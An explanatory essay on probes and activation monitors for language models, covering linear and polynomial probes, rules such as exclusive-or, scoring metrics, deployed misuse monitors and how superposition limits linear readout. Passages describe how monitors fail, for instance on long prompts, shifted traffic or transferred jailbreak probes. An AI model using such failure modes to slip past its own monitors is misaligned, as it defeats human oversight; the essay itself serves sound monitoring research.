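# How simple a probe or monitor of a model's internals can be: expressiveness, complexity and accuracy

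## What probes and monitors are, and what makes one simple or expressive

A probe is a small classifier that uses a neural network's internal activations to predict some property, such as whether the text the network is processing is a question or whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. A probe becomes a monitor when its prediction triggers an action, such as blocking an answer or sending a conversation to a reviewer. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, have trained probes for about a decade to find out what information a network holds and at which stage of its computation. Companies that build large language models adopted probes later because they require little extra computation, since the model already computes the activations they use.

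Anyone who builds a probe has to decide how powerful to make it. The simplest probes compare a weighted sum with a threshold, while the most complex are neural networks. The choice affects, among other things, what the probe's success or failure means.

### From tokens to activations

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of numbers for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the standard design, the transformer, as a shared channel that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer works in two steps. Its attention module brings in information from other positions in the text. Its multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network with a nonlinear step in the middle, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither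 step overwrites what was there before, so that, leaving aside some rescaling,

vector after a layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output.

The vector after layer 20 is therefore the token's original vector plus everything the first 20 layers added to it. An activation is this vector at one layer and one token position. It has d entries, where d depends on the model and is often in the thousands. A text of n tokens gives n activations at every layer.

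Attention carries information between positions, so an activation can reflect much more than its own token. The word "bank" starts with the same vector in every text, but a few layers later its activation can differ depending on whether the sentence has mentioned a river or a loan. A classifier that sees only that activation could tell the two cases apart. Properties that the network represents in this way are called features.

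### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants a probe for the feature "this is a question". She collects a few thousand texts and labels each one 1 or 0. She runs them through the language model and saves the activations from one layer, often one near the middle. Each text has an activation for every token but only one label, so she pools the activations, for example by averaging them over the tokens or keeping only the last one. Then she fits a classifier that predicts the label from the pooled activations. The language model's weights stay frozen, because training them too might add information about the label to the activations, and the probe would then measure an effect of its own training.

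For a linear probe, the classifier computes a score from the activation's coordinates x₁ to x_d:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Training can change only the weights w and the constant b. A logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1. The logistic loss is −log p for a text with label 1 and −log(1 − p) for a text with label 0. At p = 0.5, the loss is 0.69 for either label. For a confident mistake, such as p = 0.99 on a text that is not a question, it is 4.6. Training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss. This problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the classification depends only on how far along that direction an activation lies.

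Other kinds of probe relax this restriction. A polynomial probe also gives weights to products of coordinates, such as x₃x₇, and its degree is the largest number of factors in any product. An MLP probe passes the activation through one or more hidden layers with a nonlinear step before taking the final weighted sum. An attention probe combines the activations of a whole text, using weights that it learns to compute from the activations, so some tokens count more than others. Each of these is a probe family, a set of functions from which training picks one. The builder hopes that this function will match her intended decision rule, which maps cases to verdicts.

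A researcher cannot judge a probe on the texts she trained it on, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit chance patterns in a small sample. She needs a test set that the probe has never seen, and usually a third set, for validation, to choose settings such as the layer and the threshold. Even a test score is hard to interpret on its own. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) points out that a probe's measured performance depends on the probe, the network and the data used for each, and asks whether a result of 87.8 would be high or low, which nobody can tell without something to compare it with.

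### Where probes came from, and how they became monitors

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe under that name. Belinkov recounts that Köhn and, separately, Gupta and co-authors had already trained classifiers on word vectors in 2015 to see which grammatical and semantic properties the vectors held. Alain and Bengio studied image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In one classifier, ResNet-50, their probes' error fell from 99% on the raw image to 31% after the last block of layers, with only one very small increase along the way.

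Alain and Bengio attributed that steady fall to the layers putting the information into a more convenient form. A later layer cannot contain more information about the picture than an earlier one, because it computes its output from the earlier layer's output; information theorists call this the data processing inequality. Alain and Bengio compared a photograph of a lion with a printout of the same image file as raw code. The printout contains the same information, but a person would take much longer to find the lion in it. A linear probe succeeds when a weighted sum of the activation's values can pick up the property. This condition, called linear accessibility, is stricter than requiring only that the activation contain information about the property.

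Adding a threshold to a probe's output turns the probe into a monitor. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set a threshold above which the system can run a countermeasure instead of letting the model continue. Their work informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs on live Gemini traffic to detect cyber misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers for two of the GPT-5.6 models that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still generating it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists those classifiers among the improvements that the safeguards for OpenAI's next model build on.

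The usual alternative to a probe is to prompt a second language model to judge the conversation. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) compares that approach with logistic regression on activations. The main argument for probes is that they need less computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that probes matched or beat monitors built on language models of about a billion parameters while using orders of magnitude less computation. Larger language models did better than the probes alone, but required more computation.

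### How to score one

For example, a monitor might check 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful, and flag 80 of the harmful ones and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its false negative rate, the share of harmful messages it misses, is 20%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless messages it flags, is 2%. Its accuracy, the share of all messages it classifies correctly, is 97.8%, but a monitor that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 99%.

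The F1 score avoids that problem because it doesn't count correctly ignored messages. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged messages that are harmful, here 80 out of 278, or 29%) and recall (the share of harmful messages that the monitor flags, here 80%), which comes to 0.42. A weakness of F1 is that it falls when harmful messages become rarer, even if the monitor still flags the same share of harmful messages and the same share of harmless ones.

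All of these depend on the threshold, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful message gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. Random scores would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is useful for comparing probes, but it is a poor guide to how a monitor will perform in use. If the scores of all messages rise on new traffic, the ranking may stay the same while a fixed threshold starts to flag every message.

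Someone then has to decide which mistakes are worse. When Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because almost all real traffic is harmless. They counted a false alarm on a legitimate security question, which looks much more like an attack, less heavily than a missed attack. Different weights could make a different probe the best.

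### Can represent, can learn, does use

A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how its labels are defined. In 2023, Nanda and co-authors tested whether the activations of a small language model trained only on move lists from the board game Othello contain the state of the board. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear probes were only 62 to 75% accurate at telling black stones from white ones. The same kind of probe reached 99% at a middle layer when it had to tell "my" stones from "yours", where "my" stones belong to the player about to move.

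The labels mine/yours and black/white are closely related. Write m = +1 for a stone that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and t = +1 if the player to move has black and −1 if that player has white. A stone is black exactly when m × t = +1. Suppose that a linear probe can read both m and t from the activation, but that the network has not stored their product anywhere. No weighted sum of m and t plus a constant b can then give the colour. The scores for the two black cases (both values +1, or both −1) add up to 2b, because the weighted terms cancel, and so do the scores for the two white cases. To separate the colours, the probe would need positive scores for both cases of one colour and negative scores for both cases of the other, which is impossible if the totals are equal. A polynomial probe of degree two can give the colour using only the product m × t. More data would not help the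 linear probe, because the limit is its expressiveness, meaning which rules its family can represent at all.

Learnability is a separate matter of whether training will find the right member of the family. With activations of length 4,096, a linear probe has 4,096 weights and a constant. A full polynomial probe of degree two has about 8.4 million more weights, one for each product of two coordinates. Given a few thousand labelled board positions, a vast number of weight settings will classify every position correctly, and most of those settings have little to do with the colour of stones. The result of training a nonlinear probe, such as an MLP, can also depend on the random starting point. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probes from 100 different starts and kept the one that did best on validation data, although the gain was typically small.

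A more striking case in the same work concerns the training texts. An attention probe that had seen only short prompts missed 87.88% of the attacks embedded in very long ones. The same design, after training on long prompts as well, missed 1.34%. The family had contained a good rule for long prompts from the start, and short examples did not lead training to it. (Long examples did, but they made training 22 times as expensive.)

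An accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the property the probe predicts. A polynomial probe could learn to tell black from white almost perfectly even if the Othello model chooses all its moves on the basis of mine and yours, because the probe can do the multiplication needed to work out colour. Linear probes are less prone to this problem, but they can still find information that the network doesn't use. Barez and colleagues note that an activation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Belinkov describes an experiment with Ravichander and Hovy in which they trained models on data where a certain linguistic property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations. To find out whether a network uses what a probe finds, researchers have to alter the activation and see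 how the network's behaviour changes.

### Too simple or too flexible

A researcher who tried only linear probes for black and white would have wrongly concluded that the Othello model represents the board poorly. With a flexible probe, she would have got a high score but attributed to the model some computation that the probe did. A probe can fail because the network lacks the information or because the probe can't extract it. If a complicated probe succeeds, the network may encode the property, but the probe may instead have computed it from other information or, in bad cases, from noise in a small dataset.

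Belinkov reports the argument of Pimentel and co-authors that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a representation holds about a property. This seems right, but the estimate would not show what the network had done. By the data processing inequality, the raw text holds at least as much information as any activation the network computes from it, so an unlimited probe with unlimited data would do at least as well on the text alone. Comparisons between layers are informative because the probe is weak. There is no natural point at which a probe counts as weak, and measures of complexity, from counting weights to testing how well a probe memorises random labels, are attempts to set one.

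If a probe reliably catches cyberattacks, it hardly matters to the people using it as a monitor whether the network or the probe did the last step of the computation. Barez and colleagues accept detection as a legitimate use of probes even where nobody has shown that the network relies on what they detect. But a flexible probe that has learned accidental features of the training set, such as the typical length or phrasing of the attacks in it, will score well on a test set with the same features and then fail on real users. Barez and colleagues advise using the least expressive probe that will do unless something justifies a stronger one. For a monitor, the extra accuracy may well be the justification, provided that it holds up on traffic the builder did not collect.

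## Finding the simplest probe that can implement a given rule

For many rules, a builder can work out the least expressive probe that can implement the rule before she trains anything. She first writes the rule as a function of features, for example "flag the text if it asks how to make a poison and is not part of a novel". Then she works out how the activation represents those features, since each may have its own direction or several may share a plane or a curve. Finally, she looks for the lowest-degree polynomial in the activation that is positive for every case the rule should flag and negative for every other case. If degree one is enough, the two groups are linearly separable, and a linear probe can represent the rule.

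### Rules that a weighted sum can implement

Suppose a linear probe can exactly read each of two features, a and b, which equal 1 when present and 0 when absent. Each feature is then a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant. Any weighted sum of a and b has the same form, so a rule that is linear in the features is also linear in the activation.

A linear probe can implement "a and b" with the score a + b − 1.5, which is positive only when both features are present. It can implement "a or b" with a + b − 0.5, and the majority of three features with a + b + c − 1.5. A probe for "at least k of these n features" compares their sum with k − 0.5. Rules can also include negation, because 1 − b is linear too. The rule about poisons can use the score a − b − 0.5, where a means that the text asks for the recipe and b means that it is part of a novel.

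### Exclusive-or and parity

The simplest rule that defeats a linear probe is exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two features is present. The colour of an Othello stone is this rule in another coding, and the argument against a linear probe is the same. With features coded as 0 and 1, a linear score w₁a + w₂b + c would have to satisfy four inequalities:

- neither feature present: c < 0
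- only a present: w₁ + c > 0
- only b present: w₂ + c > 0
- both present: w₁ + w₂ + c < 0

Adding the second and third inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0, but adding the first and fourth gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c < 0, so no weights can satisfy all four.

A linear probe can compute exclusive-or if it is also given the product ab. The score a + b − 2ab − 1/2 is +1/2 when exactly one feature is present and −1/2 when neither or both are. Exclusive-or therefore has degree two.

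A linear probe can still get three of the four cases right by computing "a or b", which is wrong only when both are present. If the cases are equally common, its accuracy is 75%, although its AUROC is only 0.5. Logistic regression won't find this probe, however, because its loss on four equally common cases is lowest when both weights are zero, which gives every case a probability of 50%. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, placed two such features in an artificial 64-dimensional activation and tested whether probes could detect when they were equal. The linear probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 0.501, and a quadratic probe scored 1.000.

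Parity extends exclusive-or to n features and asks whether the number present is odd. According to a classical result, no polynomial of degree less than n can compute it. Suppose a polynomial score of degree k is positive in every odd case and negative in every even one. Parity doesn't depend on the order of the features, so averaging the score over all their orderings keeps the signs right. The average depends only on s, the number of features present, and is a polynomial in s of degree at most k. It is negative at s = 0, positive at s = 1, and keeps alternating up to s = n, so it crosses zero at least n times. A polynomial of degree k has at most k zeros, so k must be at least n.

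Degree n is also enough, because the product (1 − 2a₁)(1 − 2a₂)…(1 − 2aₙ) equals −1 when an odd number of the features are 1 and +1 when an even number are. No rule on n two-valued features needs a degree higher than n.

Lee and Kondor checked these degrees on two small Pythia language models. They gave the models sentences such as "A is true. B is false. C is true." and trained a linear probe for the truth of each letter. Then they fitted polynomials of increasing degree to the three probe scores. At all six layers tested in each model, "and" and majority needed degree one, exclusive-or needed degree two, and three-way parity needed degree three. For parity, the AUROC was 0.42 to 0.48 at degree one, at most 0.68 at degree two, and at least 0.999 at degree three.

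Lee and Kondor conclude that the degree depends on the task, not the layer. But their test was almost bound to produce this result, because the polynomials received only the three scores. If a layer had stored the exclusive-or of A and B elsewhere in the activation, the test would have missed it.

### When the network has already done the work

The degree calculated from a rule's features is an upper limit on the degree the probe needs. If a layer of the network has computed the exclusive-or of features a and b and written the result along its own direction, a linear probe can read it. With a, b and their exclusive-or on three separate directions, the four cases sit at the corners of a tetrahedron. A plane can separate any group of corners from the rest, so a linear probe can then implement all 16 rules on two features.

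In the Alignment Forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) tested whether language models store exclusive-ors that have no evident use. Rohin Shah had suggested that they might, and Marks set out to prove him wrong. He took true and false statements about the locations of cities, together with their negations, and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. He then trained linear probes on activations from layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B, taken at the full stop that ended each statement. The probes were trained to predict the exclusive-or of whether the text began with "Alice" and whether it contained the word "not", which a model has no obvious reason to compute. They predicted it almost perfectly on held-out statements, as they did in every variation he tried.

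The exclusive-or seems to be readable because of what the network learned, rather than because a high-dimensional activation contains many accidental combinations. When Marks shuffled the model's weights and retrained the probes, they could still read the two simple features, but on the exclusive-or they did no better than the 75% that a linear probe can get without any help from the network.

One commenter on the post proposed that the network never computes the exclusive-or as such. Features share attention heads and neurons, so the network may represent feature a slightly differently when feature b is present, and a small but systematic difference would be enough for a probe to recover the exclusive-or. Such interference is likely under superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Another suggestion was that early layers compute many combinations of features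 in case some are needed later.

A third commenter tried to repeat the finding on a different model, using "begins with Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews as the two features. Linear probes got above 90% on each feature but at most 75% on the exclusive-or, which may mean that the model had no separate linear representation of it. The commenter expressed low confidence in this result. In response to another comment, Marks conceded a flaw in his data. He had about 3,000 statements for activations of length 5,120, and the way he split them left the training and test sets dependent on each other. I put more weight on the finding that linear probes can read some exclusive-ors than on the claim that they can read arbitrary ones.

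Stored exclusive-ors could also make probes generalise badly. Suppose a builder trains a probe for a on texts where b is always absent. On those texts, a and the exclusive-or of a and b are identical, so the probe will learn a mixture of the two directions. When b is present, the exclusive-or is the opposite of a. If the two directions vary equally strongly, their contributions cancel and accuracy falls to 50%. Marks noted that real probes usually generalise much better than this. His probe for true statements generalised well from texts that began with Alice to texts that began with Bob, but less well from plain statements to negated ones. The most plausible reason is that the exclusive-or varies less than the simple features do. In his plots of the directions along which the activations varied most, the two simple features appeared along the first and third, but their exclusive-or appeared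 only from the sixth onwards.

Someone choosing a probe should therefore try a linear probe for the whole rule at several layers, even when the calculation gives degree two. If the linear probe's accuracy is clearly above 75% on balanced cases, the network has probably already computed part of the rule.

### Weekdays on a circle

When a feature has more than two values, the shape a network arranges them in determines which rules are simple. Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months in another. They also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calendar arithmetic, such as finding the day two days after Monday.

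Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle in a plane, and nothing else in the activation identifies the day. A linear probe draws a straight line across the plane. Saturday and Sunday are neighbours, so one line can separate them from the working days, and "weekend" has degree one. "Monday or Thursday" does not have degree one, because a line divides the circle into at most two arcs, and any arc containing both days also contains the days between them on one side or the other.

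Two lines are enough to separate Monday and Thursday from the other five days. Let L₁ be a linear score that is positive only for Monday and L₂ one that is positive only for Thursday. On Monday and Thursday, one score is positive and the other is negative, so their product is negative. On the other five days, both scores are negative, so their product is positive. The quadratic score −L₁L₂ is therefore positive on Monday and Thursday and negative on the other days.

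A polynomial of degree k can change sign at most 2k times around a circle, so the degree a weekday rule needs equals the number of separate runs of days it flags. "Monday, Wednesday or Friday" has three runs, so it needs degree three, which is the most any weekday rule needs. Lee and Kondor tested the extreme case, in which labels alternate between 2N points spaced around a circle. For every N from 2 to 8, polynomials of degree N − 1 performed at chance, while those of degree N were 98.5 to 99.5% accurate on held-out points.

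The simple linear formulas for "and", "or" and majority hold when features are close to on or off. L₁ and L₂ each take more than two values, so no linear probe can detect "Monday or Thursday", even though one can detect Monday and another can detect Thursday. For example, L₁ is slightly negative on Tuesday and strongly negative on Thursday, so adding the two scores doesn't count how many of the features are present. A reply to Marks's post made the same point about "and". Suppose that each feature is present when some quantity, spread evenly between 0 and 1, exceeds 0.5. The cases where both are present fill one quarter of a square, and no straight line separates that quarter from the rest.

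A linear probe can implement more rules about a feature when the model represents that feature along a curve that bends through more dimensions. If a model stored years along a straight line, "released in the 1970s" would need a probe of degree two, because a linear probe on a line can separate only earlier from later. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, studied how Llama 2-7b represents the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books. His method searches for the functions of the date that a linear probe can predict, rather than fixing a target in advance. He found that the dates lie along a curve that bends through several dimensions, and that linear scores can approximately pick out each decade from the 1950s to the 2010s.

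A clean circle may also be too simple a description of how weekdays are represented. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines the weekday circle using 49,678 excerpts of ordinary web text that end in the name of a day. Activations sometimes seem to fall between two days, which could mean that they have moved around the ring or that the context has shifted all seven days together. To tell these apart, the paper replaces the final day in each excerpt with each of the seven in turn and subtracts the average of the resulting activations. A shared shift can push Monday across a probe's fixed boundary even if the order of the days stays the same. A probe fitted to weekday names in short, uniform prompts might therefore fail on natural text even though its degree is right.

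### Why polynomials, of all functions

Polynomial degree is one of many ways to measure how expressive a probe is. A builder could instead limit the number of coordinates the probe uses, or let it use sine waves. Lee and Kondor argue for polynomials by asking which families of probes don't depend on how a network arranges its coordinates.

They begin with two models that always give the same output. At the end of a language model, each possible next token gets a score, which is a weighted sum of the coordinates of the final activation h. With all the weights in a matrix Λ, the scores are Λh. Let the second model have the matrix Λ* and the activation h*, also of length d, and suppose that Λ*h* = Λh for every input. Pick d tokens whose rows in Λ are linearly independent, and call the corresponding blocks of the two matrices L and V. Then Vh* = Lh. If the first model's activations span all d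 dimensions, V must be invertible, and so

h* = V⁻¹L h.

A single fixed matrix therefore converts every final activation of the first model into the corresponding activation of the second. If the scores also include a constant for each token, the activations can differ by a constant shift too, and the conversion is then an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication followed by a shift.

Real models never agree exactly, but the result still holds approximately. If the two models' scores have a root-mean-square difference of ε, a linear map matches their activations to within ε/σ, where σ is the smallest factor by which the second model's matrix stretches any vector.

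It would be odd if a property were readable in one of these models and not in the other, since they behave identically. Lee and Kondor rule this out by requiring the probe family to be stable, meaning that if a score f(x) belongs to the family, so does f(Ax + t) for every invertible matrix A and every shift t. A family limited to ten coordinates is not stable, because a matrix can spread one coordinate's content over all the others. They also require the family to be simple, meaning that its scores form a finite-dimensional linear space. Every score is then a weighted sum of functions from a fixed, finite list, and every such sum belongs to the family.

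Apart from the family that contains only zero, the families of continuous scores that meet both requirements are exactly the polynomials of degree at most k, for some k. The proof first uses shifts. A finite-dimensional space that is stable under shifts contains the derivatives of all its functions, so every function in it is a sum of polynomials multiplied by exponentials (including sine waves, which are sums of complex exponentials). Stretching then rules out the exponentials, because a family that contained eˣ would also contain e²ˣ, e³ˣ and so on, and no finite set of functions could generate them all. Only polynomials remain, and if the family contains one of degree k, mixing and shifting the coordinates generates all the others up to that degree. Linear probes are the case k = 1.

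### What the theorem leaves out

The argument from identical behaviour applies only to the final activation, because that is the only one a linear step maps directly to the output. Activations in the middle of the network still pass through attention and MLP layers, so two models could agree on every output while their middle activations differ by something more complicated than an affine map. Lee and Kondor acknowledge this limitation. Builders often train probes on activations from near the middle, so the theorem covers few of their probes.

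Some evidence suggests that affine maps are a fair approximation at earlier layers. Lee and Kondor trained probes on activations three quarters of the way through Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B and moved them to Mistral-7B with a linear map fitted on unlabelled text. A sentiment probe kept an AUROC of 0.97, and a toxicity probe fell only from 0.98 to 0.93. But a probe for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, fell from 0.97 to 0.67.

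The theorem doesn't cover MLP probes with a fixed number of hidden units, because adding two of them gives an MLP with twice as many hidden units, so their scores don't form a linear space. These probes are still stable under affine changes of coordinates, since the first layer can absorb any affine map. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer a polynomial probe to an MLP if stability is the only concern.

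A stable family of probes can represent the same rules after a change of coordinates, but training can still be sensitive to the coordinates, so they may matter in practice. Lee and Kondor retrained several probes on activations from the smallest Pythia model after each of 20 random affine changes. A small quadratic probe had a mean AUROC of 0.985 across the changes, with a standard deviation of 0.001, while an MLP of comparable size had a mean of 0.848 and a standard deviation of 0.19.

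### Keeping a quadratic probe small

At d = 4,096, a full quadratic probe has 8.4 million weights and a full cubic has about 11.5 billion. Full quadratics are slow to train even on small models. Lee and Kondor trained probes to tell singular words from plural ones in Pythia models. At d = 512, a linear probe took 38 seconds to train and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919, while a full quadratic took 44 minutes and reached 0.917. The extra weights didn't improve accuracy because grammatical number is close to linear in these models. At d = 768, the quadratic didn't finish training within their computing budget.

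A probe that saves weights by keeping only a few products of coordinates depends on the coordinate system. In an artificial regression task, Lee and Kondor fitted a full quadratic and one with only 50 products, then changed the coordinates. They could rewrite the full quadratic exactly in the new coordinates, but the smaller probe, restricted to the same 50 products, predicted far worse than always guessing the average.

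Low-rank probes avoid this. Instead of multiplying single coordinates, they multiply weighted sums of all the coordinates. A quadratic probe of rank R has the score

α₁(u₁·x + p₁)(v₁·x + q₁) + … + α_R(u_R·x + p_R)(v_R·x + q_R) + w·x + c,

where each u·x is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. An affine map only changes the weights inside the brackets, so the rank stays the same. At d = 4,096, a probe of rank one has 12,292 weights, nearly 700 times fewer than the full quadratic. It can represent exclusive-or, whose only product is that of a and b, and "Monday or Thursday", which needs only L₁L₂. Lee and Kondor call these CP probes, after the canonical polyadic decomposition of tensors. Truncated polynomial classifiers, a kind of safety monitor, also use low-rank terms.

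Restricting a quadratic probe to low rank makes training non-convex, so Lee and Kondor used 30 to 50 random starts for most of their low-rank probes and kept the result that did best on validation data. In another artificial task, probes had to predict the area of a rectangle from a 64-dimensional activation that contained its width and height. Area is a single product, so rank one is enough in principle. The rank-one probe explained 98.4% of the variance with 196 weights, the full quadratic probe explained 100% with 2,145 weights, and a linear probe explained 85.3%. Lee and Kondor think the rank-one probe probably fell short because of imperfect training.

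### Subject and verb in Pythia

Subject-verb agreement in English is a natural rule of degree two. A subject and a verb agree when both are singular or both are plural, so agreement is the opposite of exclusive-or. Lee and Kondor trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties such as number, tense and part of speech, and applied each probe to both the subject and the verb, which gave 60 scores per pair. They then fitted different classifiers, or heads, to those scores. They took the subject and the verb in every pair from different sentences, so that a head could not succeed by recognising a sentence. The table gives the AUROC of each head on held-out pairs.

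| Model | Linear head | Full quadratic head | Rank-one quadratic head | Gain of rank one over linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 | 16.8 points |
| Pythia-160m | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 19.0 points |
| Pythia-410m | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 20.0 points |

The full quadratic can represent everything that the rank-one head can, yet it did worse on all three models. It had 1,830 features and only 4,000 training pairs, and its AUROC on those pairs was at least 0.995, so it had evidently overfit. The linear heads did better than the 0.5 that a balanced exclusive-or would allow, either because the four combinations of singular and plural were not equally common or because other scores, such as those for tense, helped.

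A separate experiment on Pythia-410m compared heads that used a few probe scores with probes on the raw activations. A quadratic head on the scores had a balanced accuracy of 0.863, compared with 0.730 for a bilinear probe, which multiplies the subject's activation with the verb's. Lee and Kondor describe the head's input as five scores in one place and as nine features derived from number scores in another, but both are far fewer than the raw probe's 3,072 features. They conclude that combining the outputs of simple probes works better than looking for interactions in the full activation.

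The comparison puts the bilinear probe at a disadvantage, because it multiplied each coordinate of the subject's activation only with the same coordinate of the verb's. If number is spread over many coordinates, as it probably is, the product of the two number scores also needs the cross terms, which this probe didn't have. The probe therefore depends on the coordinate system in a way that Lee and Kondor's theory gives reason to avoid. A rank-one probe on the raw activations would have been a fairer comparison. The experiment does support training a linear probe for each feature in the rule, where labels exist, and then fitting a small quadratic to the scores. Even a fixed rule applied to thresholded scores, with no training of its own, reached 0.805.

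The gain from degree two is much smaller for rules that are nearly linear. Lee and Kondor also tested three-way "and" rules, such as "a singular noun that is the subject of its clause". Quadratic heads improved AUROC by 0.2 to 2.0 points over linear ones, probably because real probe scores are graded rather than on or off. Degree three added at most another 0.1 points.

A monitor may also need to compute an exclusive-or. Lee and Kondor looked for mismatches between a prompt and its response, where the model either complied with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. A mismatch occurs when exactly one of "the prompt is harmful" and "the response is a refusal" is true, which is their exclusive-or. The rank-one head had an AUROC of 0.976 and the linear head had 0.906.

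A linear head could not have done so well if the four combinations had been equally common. The four inequalities contradict each other only when all four cases occur. If one never occurs, the other three are linearly separable. For example, when a model almost never refuses harmless requests, the rule reduces in practice to "the prompt is harmful and the response is not a refusal", which a linear probe can represent. A builder should therefore count how often each case occurs in the monitored traffic before using a higher-degree probe.

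## How superposition limits what a linear probe can read

The degree of a rule is a useful guide only if a linear probe can read the rule's features. An activation with d dimensions has room for at most d directions at right angles to one another, and a language model probably represents far more than d features. Under this superposition, some feature directions must overlap, so a probe for one feature also responds to others, an unwanted effect called interference.

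Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a simple model of this. Each of m features has a direction aᵢ, which is a vector of length d, and a value zᵢ between −1 and 1, which is zero when the feature is absent. The activation is the sum

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m = Az,

where the matrix A has the directions as its columns. Most features are irrelevant to any one text, so the model assumes that at most k of the m values differ from zero.

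### How one feature disturbs another

In a two-dimensional activation, "about cats" might have the direction a₁ = (1, 0) and "happy" the direction a₂ = (0.6, 0.8). A probe for cats with weights a₁ then computes z₁ + 0.6z₂, where z₁ is how much the text is about cats and z₂ is how happy it is. A happy text without cats (z₁ = 0, z₂ = 1) scores 0.6, the same as a text that is somewhat about cats but not happy (z₁ = 0.6, z₂ = 0).

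Different weights solve the problem. A probe with weights b₁ = (1, −0.75), which is at right angles to a₂, computes exactly z₁. Similarly, the weights (0, 1.25) give exactly z₂. A linear probe can therefore read overlapping features exactly as long as the feature directions are linearly independent, which is possible only if there are no more features than dimensions.

This solution fails with a third feature in the same plane, because no vector except zero is at right angles to two different directions in a plane. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses three directions 120 degrees apart. A probe along the first computes z₁ − z₂/2 − z₃/2. If features are either on or off and never occur together, the probe's score is 1 when the first feature is present and −1/2 when another one is, so a threshold of 1/4 separates the cases. But if all three are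 present, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when none are present, so no probe of any kind could tell those two cases apart.

### Linear representation and linear accessibility

Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, as in the formula above. Linear accessibility means that every feature also has a weight vector bᵢ for which bᵢ·x is within some tolerance ε of zᵢ, whatever other features are present. The three features in the plane are linearly represented but not linearly accessible.

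The weights bᵢ that read feature i can differ greatly from the direction aᵢ that represents it. They only need to make bᵢ·aᵢ close to 1 and bᵢ·aⱼ close to 0 for every other feature j. Garg and colleagues construct an example in which every bᵢ is nearly at right angles to its own aᵢ, while all the aᵢ point in almost the same direction. This cannot happen if every vector must have a length close to 1, because bᵢ and aᵢ then nearly coincide. A researcher therefore can't assume that an accurate probe's weights show the direction along which the network writes the feature.

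### How many dimensions each kind of decoding needs

Suppose that someone may choose both A and the decoder, and wants to recover all m values from any activation in which at most k features are present. Up to constant factors, and with natural logarithms, the results are:

- With a suitable nonlinear decoder, k log(m/k) dimensions are enough.
- With a linear probe for each feature, k² log m dimensions are enough.
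- With a linear probe for each feature, at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions are necessary.

The first result comes from compressed sensing, a field that studies how to recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a few weighted sums. One standard decoder, basis pursuit, picks the list z with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that satisfy Az = x. This decoder is nonlinear because how it treats one coordinate of x depends on the others. It works when A maps different lists with k nonzero values to points that are well apart, as random matrices of this size usually do.

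The other two results are by Garg and colleagues. In all three, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions if k, the number of features present at once, stays fixed. Linear decoding needs more dimensions because the number required grows nearly with the square of k.

A random choice of A shows that a dimension d on the order of k² log m is enough. Each entry of A is +1/√d or −1/√d at random, and each feature's own direction is its probe. Every direction has length 1. The overlap between two of them is an average of d random signs, and the probability that it exceeds μ in size is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so once d is above (4 log m)/μ², some choice of signs keeps every overlap below μ. At most k features are present, so the total interference is below kμ. Setting μ = ε/k keeps the interference below ε and requires d to be above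 4k² log m / ε². The k is squared because the proof allows for all k interference terms having the same sign.

**Why nearly k² is necessary.** The numbers bᵢ·aⱼ form an m × m table that shows how strongly each probe responds to each feature. The diagonal entries must be close to 1. The table is a product of two matrices that share the dimension d, so its rank is at most d. A theorem that Alon published in 2003 shows that an n × n matrix with ones on the diagonal and all other entries smaller than δ has rank at least on the order of log n / (δ² log(1/δ)). If d is too small, some off-diagonal entry must therefore be larger than δ.

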